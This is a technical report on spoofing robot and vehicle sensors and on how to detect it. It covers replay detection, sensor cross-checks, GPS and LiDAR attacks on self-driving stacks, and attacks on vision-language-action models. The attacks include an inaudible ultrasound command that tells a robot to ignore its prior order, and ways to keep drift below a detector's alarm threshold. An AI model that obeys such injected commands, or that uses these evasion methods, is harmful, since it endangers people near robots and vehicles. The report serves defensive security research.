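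The test case is a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. Training penalizes the robot for coming too close to the person, since random movements near a person are risky. The design assumes that the attacker can't see the watermark and that the robot's measurements of its own joints are genuine. Both assumptions are reasonable if the attacker has only reached the camera feed, but not if the attacker controls the robot's computer. A real camera would add noise, reflections and changes in lighting.

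Having several cameras is not enough to detect a replay. Shen and colleagues consider it impractical to forge matching video for all of a robot's cameras in real time, but an attacker who replays recordings that all the cameras made at the same moment doesn't need to, because those recordings already match.

SurFi compares a fixed camera's video with the Wi-Fi signals usually already present in the room, which a person disturbs by moving through it. If the signals show movement while the video shows an empty room, the video is probably a loop. In tests with real equipment, SurFi detected up to 98.8% of mismatches with a 0.1% false alarm rate. It can only detect a replay when something in the room moves, so it is better suited to replays that hide a burglar than to ones that hide a stationary box in a robot's path.

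### Challenging a camera to prove that it is live

A system can also change something in front of the camera at random and check that the change appears in the video. *Physical Integrity Attack Detection of Surveillance Camera* (2019) describes a proposal by Valente and Cardenas to use visual challenges such as QR codes. A display in the scene shows a new code, and the video is fresh only if it contains that code. The method works only while the display is in view, so it suits a loading bay better than a robot that travels through a building. An attacker who can see the new code can also use a computer to paste it into old footage very quickly.

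**Coded light** applies the challenge to the whole scene. A lamp varies its brightness in a secret random pattern, too weakly for people to notice, and the software looks for that pattern in the video. The calculation is the same as for a physical watermark. Suppose the lamp's code varies the brightness of a wall with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the camera measures that brightness with 1% noise. The ratio is the same as in the worked example, so 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, are enough to catch about 98% of replays at a 1% false alarm rate.

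The lamp's light pattern is harder to add to old footage than a QR code because it affects each surface differently, depending on the surface's distance and angle from the lamp. An attacker with a light sensor in the room could still measure the pattern and brighten or darken old footage to match. Sunlight can make the pattern too faint to detect, and automatic exposure may partly cancel it. A robot can carry its own coded lamp, but the light weakens quickly with distance, so most of the evidence comes from nearby surfaces.

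A **commanded camera movement** can expose a recording without a lamp. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, turning it by two degrees shifts the live picture by about 43 pixels, but old footage won't shift at the right moment. If the software picks one of 16 movements at random each time, a recording has a 1 in 16 chance of matching by luck, and about a 1 in a million chance of matching five times in a row. The controller has to keep each choice secret until the camera moves, because an attacker who learns it can shift the recording by the same amount.

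Moving the camera sideways is a better test than turning it, because near objects then shift more than distant ones. If a camera moves ten centimetres to one side, an object one metre away shifts by almost six degrees and an object ten metres away by about half a degree. An attacker can't reproduce that difference by sliding a flat picture. The test also exposes a screen placed in front of the lens, because everything on the screen shifts as if it were at the same distance. In an empty corridor with plain walls, though, the software may find too few features to measure the shift.

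Little has been published on how often these camera challenges catch replays or raise false alarms in daily use. They are easiest to add to a robot that is already driving, because its movement shifts the picture and a small random change in its path shifts it in a way an attacker can't predict. A robot waiting at a door has to move its camera or use a coded lamp before it can trust an image showing that the way ahead is clear.

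## Cross-checking sensors against each other and against physics

A machine with several sensors can check for spoofing by comparing their readings, because an attacker who falsifies one sensor usually leaves the others correct. The comparison is less likely to reveal an attack if the attacker controls more of the sensors or if the false readings are consistent with the true ones.

### How many sensors can be false

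Keith Marzullo's method, from *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990), treats each reading as a range that contains the true value as long as the sensor works correctly. Suppose the delivery robot has three estimates of its position along its route:

| Source | Range |
|---|---|
| Satellite position | 100 to 104 metres |
| LiDAR matching | 92 to 96 metres |
| Odometry (wheel counts and motion sensors) | 93 to 97 metres |

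The satellite range doesn't overlap the other two, so at least one source is wrong. If at most one is wrong, the true position must lie where two ranges overlap. The only overlap runs from 93 to 96 metres, so the robot can carry on with that position and identify the satellite position as false. In general, if at most *f* of *n* sensors are false, the machine keeps every value that lies in at least *n* − *f* ranges.

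A careful attacker would stay closer to the truth. If the false satellite range were 95 to 99 metres, the robot would keep everything from 93 to 97 and couldn't tell which source was false, but the attacker would have stretched the result by only one metre. Every value the robot keeps lies in two ranges, at least one of which is correct, so a single false sensor can't push the result beyond the correct ranges.

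Two false sensors that agree with each other can defeat a cross-check. If the spoofed satellite range is 100 to 104 metres and the attacker also shifts the odometry range to 101 to 105, the robot settles on the overlap, 101 to 104, and rejects the LiDAR, its only correct source.

The method also depends on realistic ranges. If they are too narrow, the robot will reject untampered sensors, and if they are too wide, an attacker can falsify readings by more without being detected. Odometry needs a range that grows with the distance travelled. An error of 1% is two metres either way after 200 metres and five metres after 500.

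A defender should count sensors as one if a single attack could falsify them all. One transmitter can imitate both GPS and Galileo, and one malicious program can alter every camera feed that passes through the same computer.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied how many false sensors a machine can tolerate, however wrong their readings, if it can also use the equations for its own movement. They proved that the number must always be less than half the total. Almost all systems can tolerate any number below half, which means one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six.

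Suppose two of a robot's four sensors place it at the loading bay and the other two place it at the main entrance. The readings would be the same whichever pair was false, so no calculation can show which pair is false.

For a machine to correct *q* false sensors, more than 2*q* of its sensors must change their readings between any two states it might be in. Having more than 2*q* sensors in total is not enough. Suppose a robot has two position sensors and three speed sensors. If its true position were ten metres further on, only the two position sensors would read differently. Two is not more than 2 × 1, so the robot can't correct even one false position sensor, although five sensors would normally be enough to correct two. It can detect that the position sensors disagree, but it needs a third source of position, or a starting point it trusts, to tell which is right.

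Taking more readings can raise the number of false sensors a machine can correct for, but only until it has taken as many time steps as there are quantities in its state, such as position, speed and heading. An engineer can sometimes raise that number further by changing how the machine's controller responds to its state. Fawzi and colleagues showed that this need not make the control worse. However, the controller needs uncorrupted readings, so the method would help a remote monitoring centre whose data links are under attack more than a robot whose own sensors are.

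The proof assumes linear equations, readings without noise and a fixed set of false sensors. The last assumption is reasonable for an attacker who has to break into each sensor, but less so for one who can turn a laser from one sensor to another. With noise, a machine can't detect an error smaller than the sensors' normal variation.

Finding the false sensors can require a lot of computation, because the most reliable method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. Ten sensors have 1,024 possible combinations, which is manageable, but 20 have about a million. Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method, which minimises the total size of the suspected errors instead of the number of false sensors, but it can't always correct for as many false sensors.

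Attackers may also interfere with the motors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives the conditions under which a machine can still work out its state when some sensor readings and some control inputs are false.

### False readings that agree

An attacker who controls enough sensors can make the false readings agree with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter described this attack in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). Power grids estimate their state from many meters and use residuals to find bad readings. The readings follow the equation

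*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the true state, *H* describes what each sensor would report in a given state, and *e* is noise. The system finds the state that best fits the readings, and the residual is the part of the readings that this state doesn't explain.

Now suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by an amount *c*. The attacker calculates how every reading would change if the state really had shifted by *c*, which is *Hc*, and adds exactly that:

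*a* = *Hc*

The readings become *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*. The best-fitting state moves by *c*, and the residual doesn't change. Any alarm based on the residual is therefore as likely to go off as it would be without the attack.

Two sensors that measure the same distance of 10 metres show the difference:

| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
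| One sensor shifted by 2 | 12 and 10 | 11 | +1 and −1 |
| Both sensors shifted by 2 | 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 |

When one sensor is false, the residuals show that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. A second false sensor can move the estimate further from the truth and leave no sign of a fault in the residuals.

The attacker has to know *H*, at least roughly, and control every sensor that would respond to the shift. A defender can use this to choose which sensors to protect. In the example, protecting either sensor is enough, because any false shift would then conflict with its reading. A machine that estimates several quantities needs enough protected sensors to determine all of the quantities from those sensors alone. For a robot's position on a floor, one protected source that gives both coordinates could be enough, such as a camera that reads ceiling markers and sends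 its data over its own authenticated link.

### Where sensor fusion has failed

Sensor fusion stops many attacks that ignore the other sensors. The attacks that have defeated it exploit moments when the system gives one sensor unusual weight, or details that the other sensors can't measure.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the localisation program in Baidu's Apollo, which combines satellite positions, LiDAR matching and motion sensors. For each ten-second window in a four-minute recording of a real drive, they searched for the most damaging false satellite positions. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack couldn't shift the estimated position sideways by 0.9 metres, the error they calculated would take a car off a local road. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 centimetres.

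But in 14% of the windows, the error exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. In those windows, the program assigned more uncertainty than usual to its own position estimate or to the LiDAR's. In the Kalman filter formula from earlier, more uncertainty in the car's own estimate gives the satellite position more weight. If the car's own estimate has a typical error of 10 centimetres and the satellite position has one of 30 centimetres, the variances are 0.01 and 0.09, and *K* is 0.1. A false satellite position half a metre to the side then moves the estimate by 5 centimetres. If the car's typical error rises to 30 centimetres, *K* becomes 0.5 and the same false position moves the estimate by 25 centimetres.

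Once the estimate has moved far enough, the correct LiDAR position has a large residual, so the program rejects it as an outlier and leaves the false position uncorrected.

An attacker outside the car can't see how uncertain the program's position estimate is, but can follow the car and watch how it moves. The attacker first adds a small, steady sideways offset to the satellite position. If the car shifts noticeably in its lane, the satellite position probably has more weight than usual, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly. On six recorded drives, with up to two minutes for each attempt, the attack shifted the estimate far enough to take the car off the road at least 97% of the time and far enough to put it in the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average.

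These figures somewhat favor the attacker because they come from the settings that worked best on each recording. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings in advance with a profiling method, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. They also assumed that the attacker can track the car and control the false position closely. But for five of the six drives, they gave the program perfect LiDAR positions, which made the attack harder.

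During the attack, the program repeatedly rejects the LiDAR position while accepting the satellite position, and an engineer can treat a run of such rejections as an alarm instead of routine filtering. Comparing the program's position estimate with a second one that never uses satellite data also helps, and this approach worked in simulation against the moving false wall described earlier. A camera that measures the distance to the lane lines would be another independent check, since 0.9 metres is a large part of a lane's width. Shen and colleagues point out that self-driving systems like Apollo rely entirely on the localisation program for lane position, so the car can drive off the road even when obstacle detection works perfectly.

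The quality of the fusion also matters. Apollo's program failed against random false positions 3.7% of the time, while two other fusion programs, made for general robotics and accurate only to one to two metres, failed more than 95% of the time.

**Cameras and LiDAR** have a different weakness, because a single camera shows an object's direction but doesn't measure its distance. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first added false LiDAR points without regard to what the camera showed. These attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four detectors that combined camera and LiDAR data. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

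They then placed the false points behind or in front of a real car, along the camera's line of sight. The camera still showed a car in that direction, so the image seemed to confirm the false points. In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added 20 false points about seven metres behind it, and the detector reported the car at the false position instead of the real one.

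| Attack | Fused system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random false satellite positions | Apollo localisation | Off the road in 3.7% of attempts |
| False satellite positions timed to uncertain moments | Apollo localisation, same recording | Off the road in 98% of attempts |
| False LiDAR points placed without regard to the camera | Three of four camera and LiDAR detectors | Generally below 5% |
| False LiDAR points in line with a real car | All four detectors | Possible for nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away |

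The last figure means that for nearly every car, at least one of the many simulated combinations of distance and number of points produced a false object. It isn't a success rate per attempt, and an attacker on the road would have to find a good combination without trying them all. However, the attack needed fewer than 20 points on average against nearly all the detectors, and the points didn't have to form the shape of a car. Hiding the real car was harder. At 35 metres, it was possible for about half of the cars with every detector except EPNET.

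In a simulation with Apollo's driving software, false LiDAR points in line with a real car made the victim vehicle brake hard and stop in its lane. The researchers also produced such points with real equipment, but only while the attacker and the victim's LiDAR were stationary. That LiDAR was a VLP-16, which doesn't randomize its pulse timing. Randomized timing should make this attack much harder.

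The most direct defence is to measure distance a second way, with radar or with a pair of cameras whose two views are compared. Even a single camera offers a rough check, because a car 1.8 metres wide fills 4.1 degrees of the view at 25 metres and only 3.2 degrees at 32. This could expose a false shift of seven metres but probably not one of two metres, since real cars differ in width. Hallyburton and colleagues expected one published defence, which uses a pair of cameras, to miss the attack. It checks whether LiDAR points exist for a small set of features in the images, and false points behind a real object don't affect that check.

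An attacker can also try to spoof both sensors at once. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combines an infrared image projected at the camera with false LiDAR points in the same place. They pasted pictures of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car farther away.

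This is weak evidence about real vehicles because it is a single illustrative result, and nobody projected any light or spoofed a LiDAR. Most car cameras have filters that block much of the infrared, and the attacker would have to synchronise the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. The detector, PointPillars, normally uses only LiDAR data, and Hallyburton and colleagues list it among the LiDAR-only models, so the false pedestrian in the camera image may have made no difference. The danger is still real, because the mathematics of matching false readings shows that comparing sensors can't expose them when they are wrong in the same way. How often an attacker could achieve that on the road is unknown.

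Researchers have tested few other attacks against sensor fusion, as the earlier count of published tests showed. Defenders can reasonably conclude that a second sensor makes an attack considerably harder if it measures the same property as the first. For example, a camera that confirms an object's direction doesn't confirm its distance.

### Shadows, motion and vehicle dynamics

A machine can also check whether a reading is physically possible. This works even with a single sensor, because an attacker who fakes an object must also fake every effect a real one would have.

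**Missing shadows** can reveal a false object in LiDAR data. Laser light doesn't pass through a car, so the area behind a real car should contain no points. The shadow on level ground ends at

distance of the object × sensor height ÷ (sensor height − object height)

If a LiDAR 1.8 metres above the ground detects a car 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 10 metres, its shadow should reach 60 metres. If the scan still shows the road surface in the shadow, the detection is probably false. A box half a metre tall at the same distance casts a shadow that ends at 13.8 metres, so there is much less evidence for small objects.

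*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) scores how unusual the lidar shadow behind a detected object looks, and reports more than 94% accuracy in recognising abnormal shadows. CARLO, an earlier check, counts the laser beams that seem to pass through the object.

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt both checks, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, and tested them against false points in line with a real car. Of the attacks that had fooled the detectors, at least 92% got past CARLO, and between 58% and 91% got past Shadow-Catcher, depending on the detector. A false object behind a real car already lies in that car's shadow, where the scan is empty, so the attacker has a convincing shadow without having to create one.

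Shadow-Catcher's false alarms were a bigger problem than its missed attacks. It rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, so a vehicle that relied on it would ignore most of the traffic. Hallyburton and colleagues give two reasons why the original results were different. The original tests used the true outlines of objects, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have, and the method's settings were adjusted on the same data used to test it. The retest has a weakness too, because the researchers had no access to the original program and wrote their own version. Even so, a buyer should ask for results that use the outlines from the vehicle's own detector.

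CARLO worked well against simple false objects close in front of the vehicle, but at 30 metres the attacks succeeded about as often as without it. At that distance fewer laser beams hit an object, so a false car looks more like a real one.

An attacker who knows the check can also use it to hide real objects. If the attacker adds points behind a real car, the beams seem to pass through the car, so CARLO discards the car as false. With at most 200 randomly placed points, this succeeded more than 40% of the time against real objects 50 metres away. A physical check is therefore safer if it marks an object as doubtful instead of deleting it.

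**Impossible motion** is another sign of falsified data. Suppose a parked car appears two metres further on in the next scan, a tenth of a second later. It would have had to average 20 metres per second from a standstill, which no car can do. Trackers already do a version of this check when they compare each detection with the predicted position.

However, an attacker can move a false object smoothly. In one simulation by Hallyburton and colleagues, a false car seemed to accelerate towards the victim at a junction. The tracker, which used a standard residual test, accepted eight of the ten false detections over two seconds and predicted a collision about one second later. In another, the victim followed a real car on a motorway at 25 metres per second. Five false detections in one second made the real car seem to pull away, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up towards it.

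*PhyScout* (2024) extends this kind of check to both space and time, so a reading has to fit the surrounding scene and the readings before it. Zhang and colleagues find that consistency checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare. The checks rely on most attackers being unable to control a false reading exactly or keep it up in every frame. A smooth, well-aimed attack is therefore the hardest to detect, and a detection rate measured against crude attacks doesn't show how often the checks would catch one.

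**Vehicle dynamics** provide a check on sensor readings of the machine's own movement. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) uses the equations of motion for a drone or ground vehicle to predict what its sensors should report after each command. A drone that tilts forward should accelerate forward, and a car that turns its wheels should change heading at a rate that depends on its speed. SAVIOR uses nonlinear equations, which fit sharp turns and fast manoeuvres better than a linear model does. More accurate predictions mean smaller differences between predicted and actual readings in normal operation, so the alarm can be more sensitive without constant false alarms.

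SAVIOR also adds up residuals over time with a method called the cumulative sum:

new total = old total + residual − allowance

The total never falls below zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold. The allowance absorbs ordinary errors, but a small, persistent residual builds up in the total.

The slow attack on the delivery robot described near the beginning shows how much this helps. Its drift of 20 centimetres per second produced a steady residual of one metre. With an allowance of half a metre, the total grows by about half a metre every second. But satellite positions are noisy, and the typical residual without an attack is 2.2 metres, so the threshold has to be about 27 metres to keep false alarms to roughly one an hour. The alarm then takes about a minute, by which time the robot's position is wrong by about 11 metres.

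The cumulative sum therefore detects an attack the simpler detector would never catch, but too late to stop the robot from missing the door. A more accurate receiver would help more than a more sophisticated formula, because with half the noise, the threshold could be much lower and the alarm would come sooner.

An adaptive attacker who knows the allowance can keep the average residual just below it and rarely trigger the alarm. In this example, the drift would be just under 10 centimetres per second, or about six metres per minute. A detection rate gives little information about such an attacker. A more useful figure is how far off course the machine can go before the alarm goes off, both for the slowest drift the detector can catch and for one it can't. A defender can compare that distance with the width of the lane or corridor.

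### Comparison between vehicles

Other machines can provide evidence that an attacker beside one vehicle can't easily falsify. If a car's LiDAR shows an empty junction but two other cars report a pedestrian there, the first car has a reason to slow down. Zhang and colleagues list proposals in which vehicles compare satellite positions, camera images or LiDAR scans, and note that all these proposals depend on good communication and on which sources the vehicles trust.

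The limit of fewer than half applies here too, but it counts only the vehicles that can see the place in question. Suppose ten vehicles are near a junction and two of them send false reports. The honest vehicles are in the majority, but if a lorry blocks the view of all but three, and those three include both dishonest vehicles, the false report has the majority. Each message should therefore distinguish between a space the vehicle can see is empty and a space it can't see, because the lack of a report from a vehicle with a blocked view is not evidence that the space is empty.

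The attacker may also pretend to be many vehicles at once. Certificates make this harder if each vehicle has only one valid identity at a time. But vehicles often change identities to protect their owners' privacy, and they may hold several certificates for that purpose. The receiver needs a way to prevent one vehicle from using them all at once, because otherwise a single radio could outvote the real vehicles nearby.

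Even genuine reports don't match exactly. If a vehicle's heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres to one side. If its message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, an object moving at 50 km/h has travelled 1.4 metres in that time. The vehicles' own position errors add to this. A comparison may therefore have to tolerate differences of two or three metres. It can then confirm that a car exists but can't detect a false shift within a lane.

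Comparison also fails if the same attack reaches every vehicle, as in the earlier example of a drone swarm whose positions all shift together. A fixed roadside sensor helps in this case because its surveyed position doesn't change. It can also monitor a junction continuously, but it becomes an attractive target if many vehicles rely on it.

A vehicle can limit the harm from false reports by letting a single outside report make it more cautious, but never less. A warning about a pedestrian can then slow the vehicle down, but a message that the road is clear can't override what its own sensors detect. An attacker can still stop every vehicle on a road by inventing an obstacle, so a vehicle also needs to record which senders repeatedly report things that its own sensors fail to confirm at close range.

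## Robots and software agents run by large AI models

Most of the checks described so far work on intermediate results, such as a detected car or a position estimate. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. It may produce no intermediate results that an engineer can read, so a defender can mainly check its inputs and outputs.

Software agents built on language models, which read thermometers, cameras or machine logs through tools, have a different weakness. They can reason in words about whether a reading makes sense, but the limited evidence suggests that they often fail to act on contradictions in their input.

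### One model from camera to motor

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder turns each image into long lists of numbers, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into movements. Many models also receive the positions of the robot's joints. The lists may represent a person three metres ahead, but no single number in them stands for the distance, so an engineer can't compare it with the LiDAR's figure.

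Many vision-language-action (VLA) models plan a batch of movements from a single observation. A batch of 50 movements at 25 per second lasts two seconds. A robot that finishes each batch before using a new image would act on one falsified image for the full two seconds.

The robot's mistaken movement then affects what it sees next. If a false image makes an arm reach five centimetres too far to the left, the camera on its wrist shows a different part of the table. The next image, though genuine, may look unlike anything in the training data, but the model can sometimes use it to correct itself. Liu and colleagues point out that how much an attack changes an image is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

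### Eight sensor attacks on four models

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight sensor attacks on four VLA models: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast. The AI conference AAAI published the study in March 2026.

Six of the attacks targeted cameras. Two used lasers to blind the camera or add coloured stripes to the picture. Two used radio interference with the camera's data link to discolour stripes of the picture or cut part of it out (truncation). One used a projector to add a false pattern, and one used ultrasound to blur the picture through the image stabiliser. The two microphone attacks drowned out the spoken instruction with noise or added a false one.

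Lu and colleagues first reproduced these effects in a simulator called Libero, partly using their own recordings of real attacks, and tested each camera attack at three strengths. They then attacked a real robot arm, equipped with two cameras and a microphone, that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The simulated figures in the table are success rates for "Object" tasks, in which the robot moves various objects to set places, with the camera attacks at full strength. The figures for the real arm are successes out of ten trials.

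| Attack | OpenVLA, simulated | pi0, simulated | OpenVLA, real | OpenVLA-OFT, real | pi0, real | pi0-fast, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 98.8% | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0% | 78.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected pattern | 66.8% | 97.8% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 2.0% | 96.0% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Radio stripes | 59.0% | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Radio truncation | 0% | 94.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
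| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 83.4% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise over the instruction | 0% | 27.2% | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False instruction added | 77.6% | 90.2% | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

On the real arm, the four models together completed 12 of 240 trials under camera attacks, 11 of them with pi0. The arm sometimes dropped things it was holding, hit objects, picked up the wrong ones or moved erratically instead of stopping harmlessly.

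Ten trials are enough to show a drop from ten successes to none, but not a much smaller one. OpenVLA succeeded in five trials without an attack and three after a false instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why pi0 did so much worse on the real arm

The simulated and real results roughly agree for OpenVLA but not for pi0 or pi0-fast, though Lu and colleagues conclude that the two sets agree well. In simulation, both pi0 models completed at least 78% of Object tasks under every camera attack. On the real arm, pi0 completed 11 of 60 trials under camera attacks and pi0-fast completed none. Chance can't explain the gap, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would fail ten times in a row only about once in four million attempts.

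One likely reason is memorisation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have learned which movements go with which scene and instruction, so they could finish a task without seeing it clearly. That works in a simulator whose scenes hardly change, but on a real table a memorised movement can miss a block that is slightly out of place. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) cites a test in which four leading VLA models succeeded at least 90% of the time on the standard Libero tasks and almost never after small changes to the tasks and the objects' positions.

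The simulated attacks may also have been too mild. The simulator imitated laser blinding by mixing two pictures:

attacked image = 0.1 × original image + 0.9 × laser pattern

If the block and the table differ by 100 brightness levels in the original, they still differ by about ten in the attacked image, and a neural network can use that difference. A real laser can drive the pixels to their maximum brightness, which leaves no difference.

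Training could also be a factor, because the researchers adapted the models to the real arm with one hour of demonstrations of a single task. This may have made the models depend on images that look just like the ones in the demonstrations. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a high score against simulated sensor attacks is weak evidence that a VLA model will withstand real ones.

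### Commands that nobody can hear

An attacker can speak to a robot without anyone in the room noticing, because a microphone's electronics can turn ultrasound into apparent speech. The attacker plays a tone too high for people to hear and varies its loudness to follow a recorded sentence. If *m* is the sentence, the signal is

input = (1 + *m*) × tone

A perfect amplifier would only make this larger, and a filter would then remove it as ultrasound. Real amplifiers distort slightly, which adds a small amount of the input squared. The square of the tone averages ½, so the distortion contains

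(1 + *m*)² ÷ 2 = ½ + *m* + *m*² ÷ 2

The middle term is the sentence at normal pitch. The filter removes the ultrasound and passes the sentence to the speech recogniser. The last term is a by-product that ordinary speech doesn't have, so a detector can look for it, particularly at very low frequencies. A laser whose brightness varies with the sentence's sound wave can have a similar effect by acting on the microphone directly.

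Lu and colleagues sent such signals to the robot's microphone and recorded what it picked up. Their false instruction told the robot to ignore its previous order and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT obeyed almost every time, so its success rate on the original tasks was between 0% and 7% across the four groups of simulated tasks, while pi0's stayed between 57% and 92%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to a component that makes OpenVLA-OFT follow instructions more closely. A model that carries on after a false order to stay still may also carry on when its owner gives the same order, so ignoring the attacker isn't necessarily a strength, and an emergency stop shouldn't depend on the model.

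When noise left OpenVLA-OFT with no usable instruction, it still completed 97.6% of the simulated Object tasks, because each scene had only one task and the model could infer it from the picture. Where the same scene allowed several goals, its success rate fell to 10.2%. A robot that guesses its task may act when nobody has given it one, so its software should refuse to start without a clear instruction.

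Several defences follow from how the attacks work. An acoustic filter in front of the microphone can block ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier, and an opaque cover can block light. A robot with several microphones can check that a command reached all of them, as a real voice would, because a narrow laser beam reaches only one. The robot can also repeat an instruction aloud before acting on it, or accept risky instructions only through an authenticated app. Lu and colleagues tested none of these defences. They did try training as a defence, but only against the camera attacks.

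### Training on attacked images

That training mixed attacked images into the data at a rate of 30%, with the type and strength of attack chosen at random. The table shows success rates on simulated Object tasks under medium-strength attacks, before and after the training.

| Attack | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 61.0% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
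| Projected pattern | 70.0% | 74.4% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Laser stripes | 34.0% | 85.2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Radio stripes | 62.8% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Radio truncation | 0.6% | 3.4% | 74.0% | 96.6% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 66.6% | 51.0% | 99.0% |

Training greatly improved OpenVLA's resistance to blur but hardly improved its resistance to truncation. Blur leaves objects roughly where they were in the picture, while truncation, as simulated here, deletes a band one-fifth of the picture's height and moves everything below it up. If the picture covers one metre of table from top to bottom, an object below the cut appears 20 centimetres from its true place, and training on that picture alone cannot teach the model where to move the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses several cameras and the robot's joint positions, recovered almost completely. This suggests that training helps most when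 the model has another input to rely on.

The training lowered OpenVLA's success rate without an attack by only about three percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the training used the same six types of attack as the test. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would perform under a new type of attack, although Lu and colleagues describe it as robustness to disturbances outside the normal data. The improvement also comes from the simulator, whose predictions for pi0 were badly wrong.

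Training can also teach a model to ignore information it needs. Watanabe and colleagues shone a coloured spotlight on a robot's workspace. The camera reports the scene correctly, so this isn't a sensor attack as defined here, but it exposes the same weakness. In simulation, the most damaging spotlight settings they found cut the success rate on Object tasks of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, from 89.4% to zero, and random settings cut it to 7.8%. A version trained on images with randomly altered colours succeeded 93.2% of the time under the most damaging light.

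Retraining made the model worse at a task in which a real arm had to choose between a red and a blue ball. Under normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the retrained one in 48.8%. About nine in ten of the retrained model's failures involved a ball of the wrong colour. The model had coped with the spotlight by ignoring colour. A simple test with greyscale images reveals this. The original model's success rate on Object tasks fell to 10%, while the retrained model's was 90.5%, about the same as with colour.

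Watanabe and colleagues then varied the brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness of the training images, but not the hue. SmolVLA now succeeded in 95% of the colour-dependent trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. A second model, pi0.5, reached only 51.3% and 55%, but it had often confused the colours before any retraining. Buyers should ask for results on tasks that depend on the properties varied in training, since an ordinary benchmark may not show the loss.

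*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) retrained the visual encoder so that the model keeps its attention on the gripper and the target. In 2,000 trials with real robots, this raised the average success rate under attack from 23% to 67.4%. However, the attacks were printed patches, and lasers and radio interference alter the camera image in other ways.

### Comparing the picture with the arm's joints

A robot arm has one object in view whose position it can measure without the camera, namely itself. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this to check the model's vision in three steps:

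1. From the joint sensors, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, they calculate where the arm should appear in the picture.
2. They search the output of the visual encoder for the parts of the picture that the model treats as robot arm.
3. They measure how far those parts are from where the arm should be.

The score is

score = √(sum of share of arm-likeness × distance²)

If the model places 80% of the arm-likeness on the real arm and 20% on a spot ten image squares away, the score is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5 squares. When the score passes a threshold, the defence hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the model, a few at a time, until the score falls. The defence doesn't require retraining the model.

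OpenVLA, controlling a real robot arm, put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials. With an adversarial patch in view, it succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and 16 of 20 with it. The defence detected the attack in all 20 trials.

The comparison with the joints mattered most when the false content looked natural. When Wang and colleagues added a second robot arm to the picture, five detectors that relied on images alone scored between 0.48 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The joint comparison scored 0.97 for OpenVLA and 0.95 for pi0. They also tested an adaptive attacker, using a patch designed to keep the detection score low. In simulation, the patch lost so much influence over the robot that it did little more harm than random noise.

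These results are encouraging, but they cover patches and an added arm, not injected signals. By the same logic, the score should rise if truncation moves the arm in the picture or a replayed video shows the arm in an earlier position, but this would need testing. The check cannot detect an attack that changes only the rest of the scene, for instance by removing a person's hand. A knock that shifts the camera could also cause false alarms until someone recalibrates it.

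The method also assumes that no one has tampered with the joint sensor data. The malicious code that Shen and colleagues ran on a robot arm's computer, described earlier, falsified this kind of data. An attacker with that much access could supply joint positions that match the false picture.

### Explanations as a warning sign

Some driving models write a short explanation with each planned path, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. These explanations again give a defender something to read. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a changed explanation signals a changed path. They gave NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 images from 1,996 driving scenes, then the same images with added noise, fog, darkness or glare.

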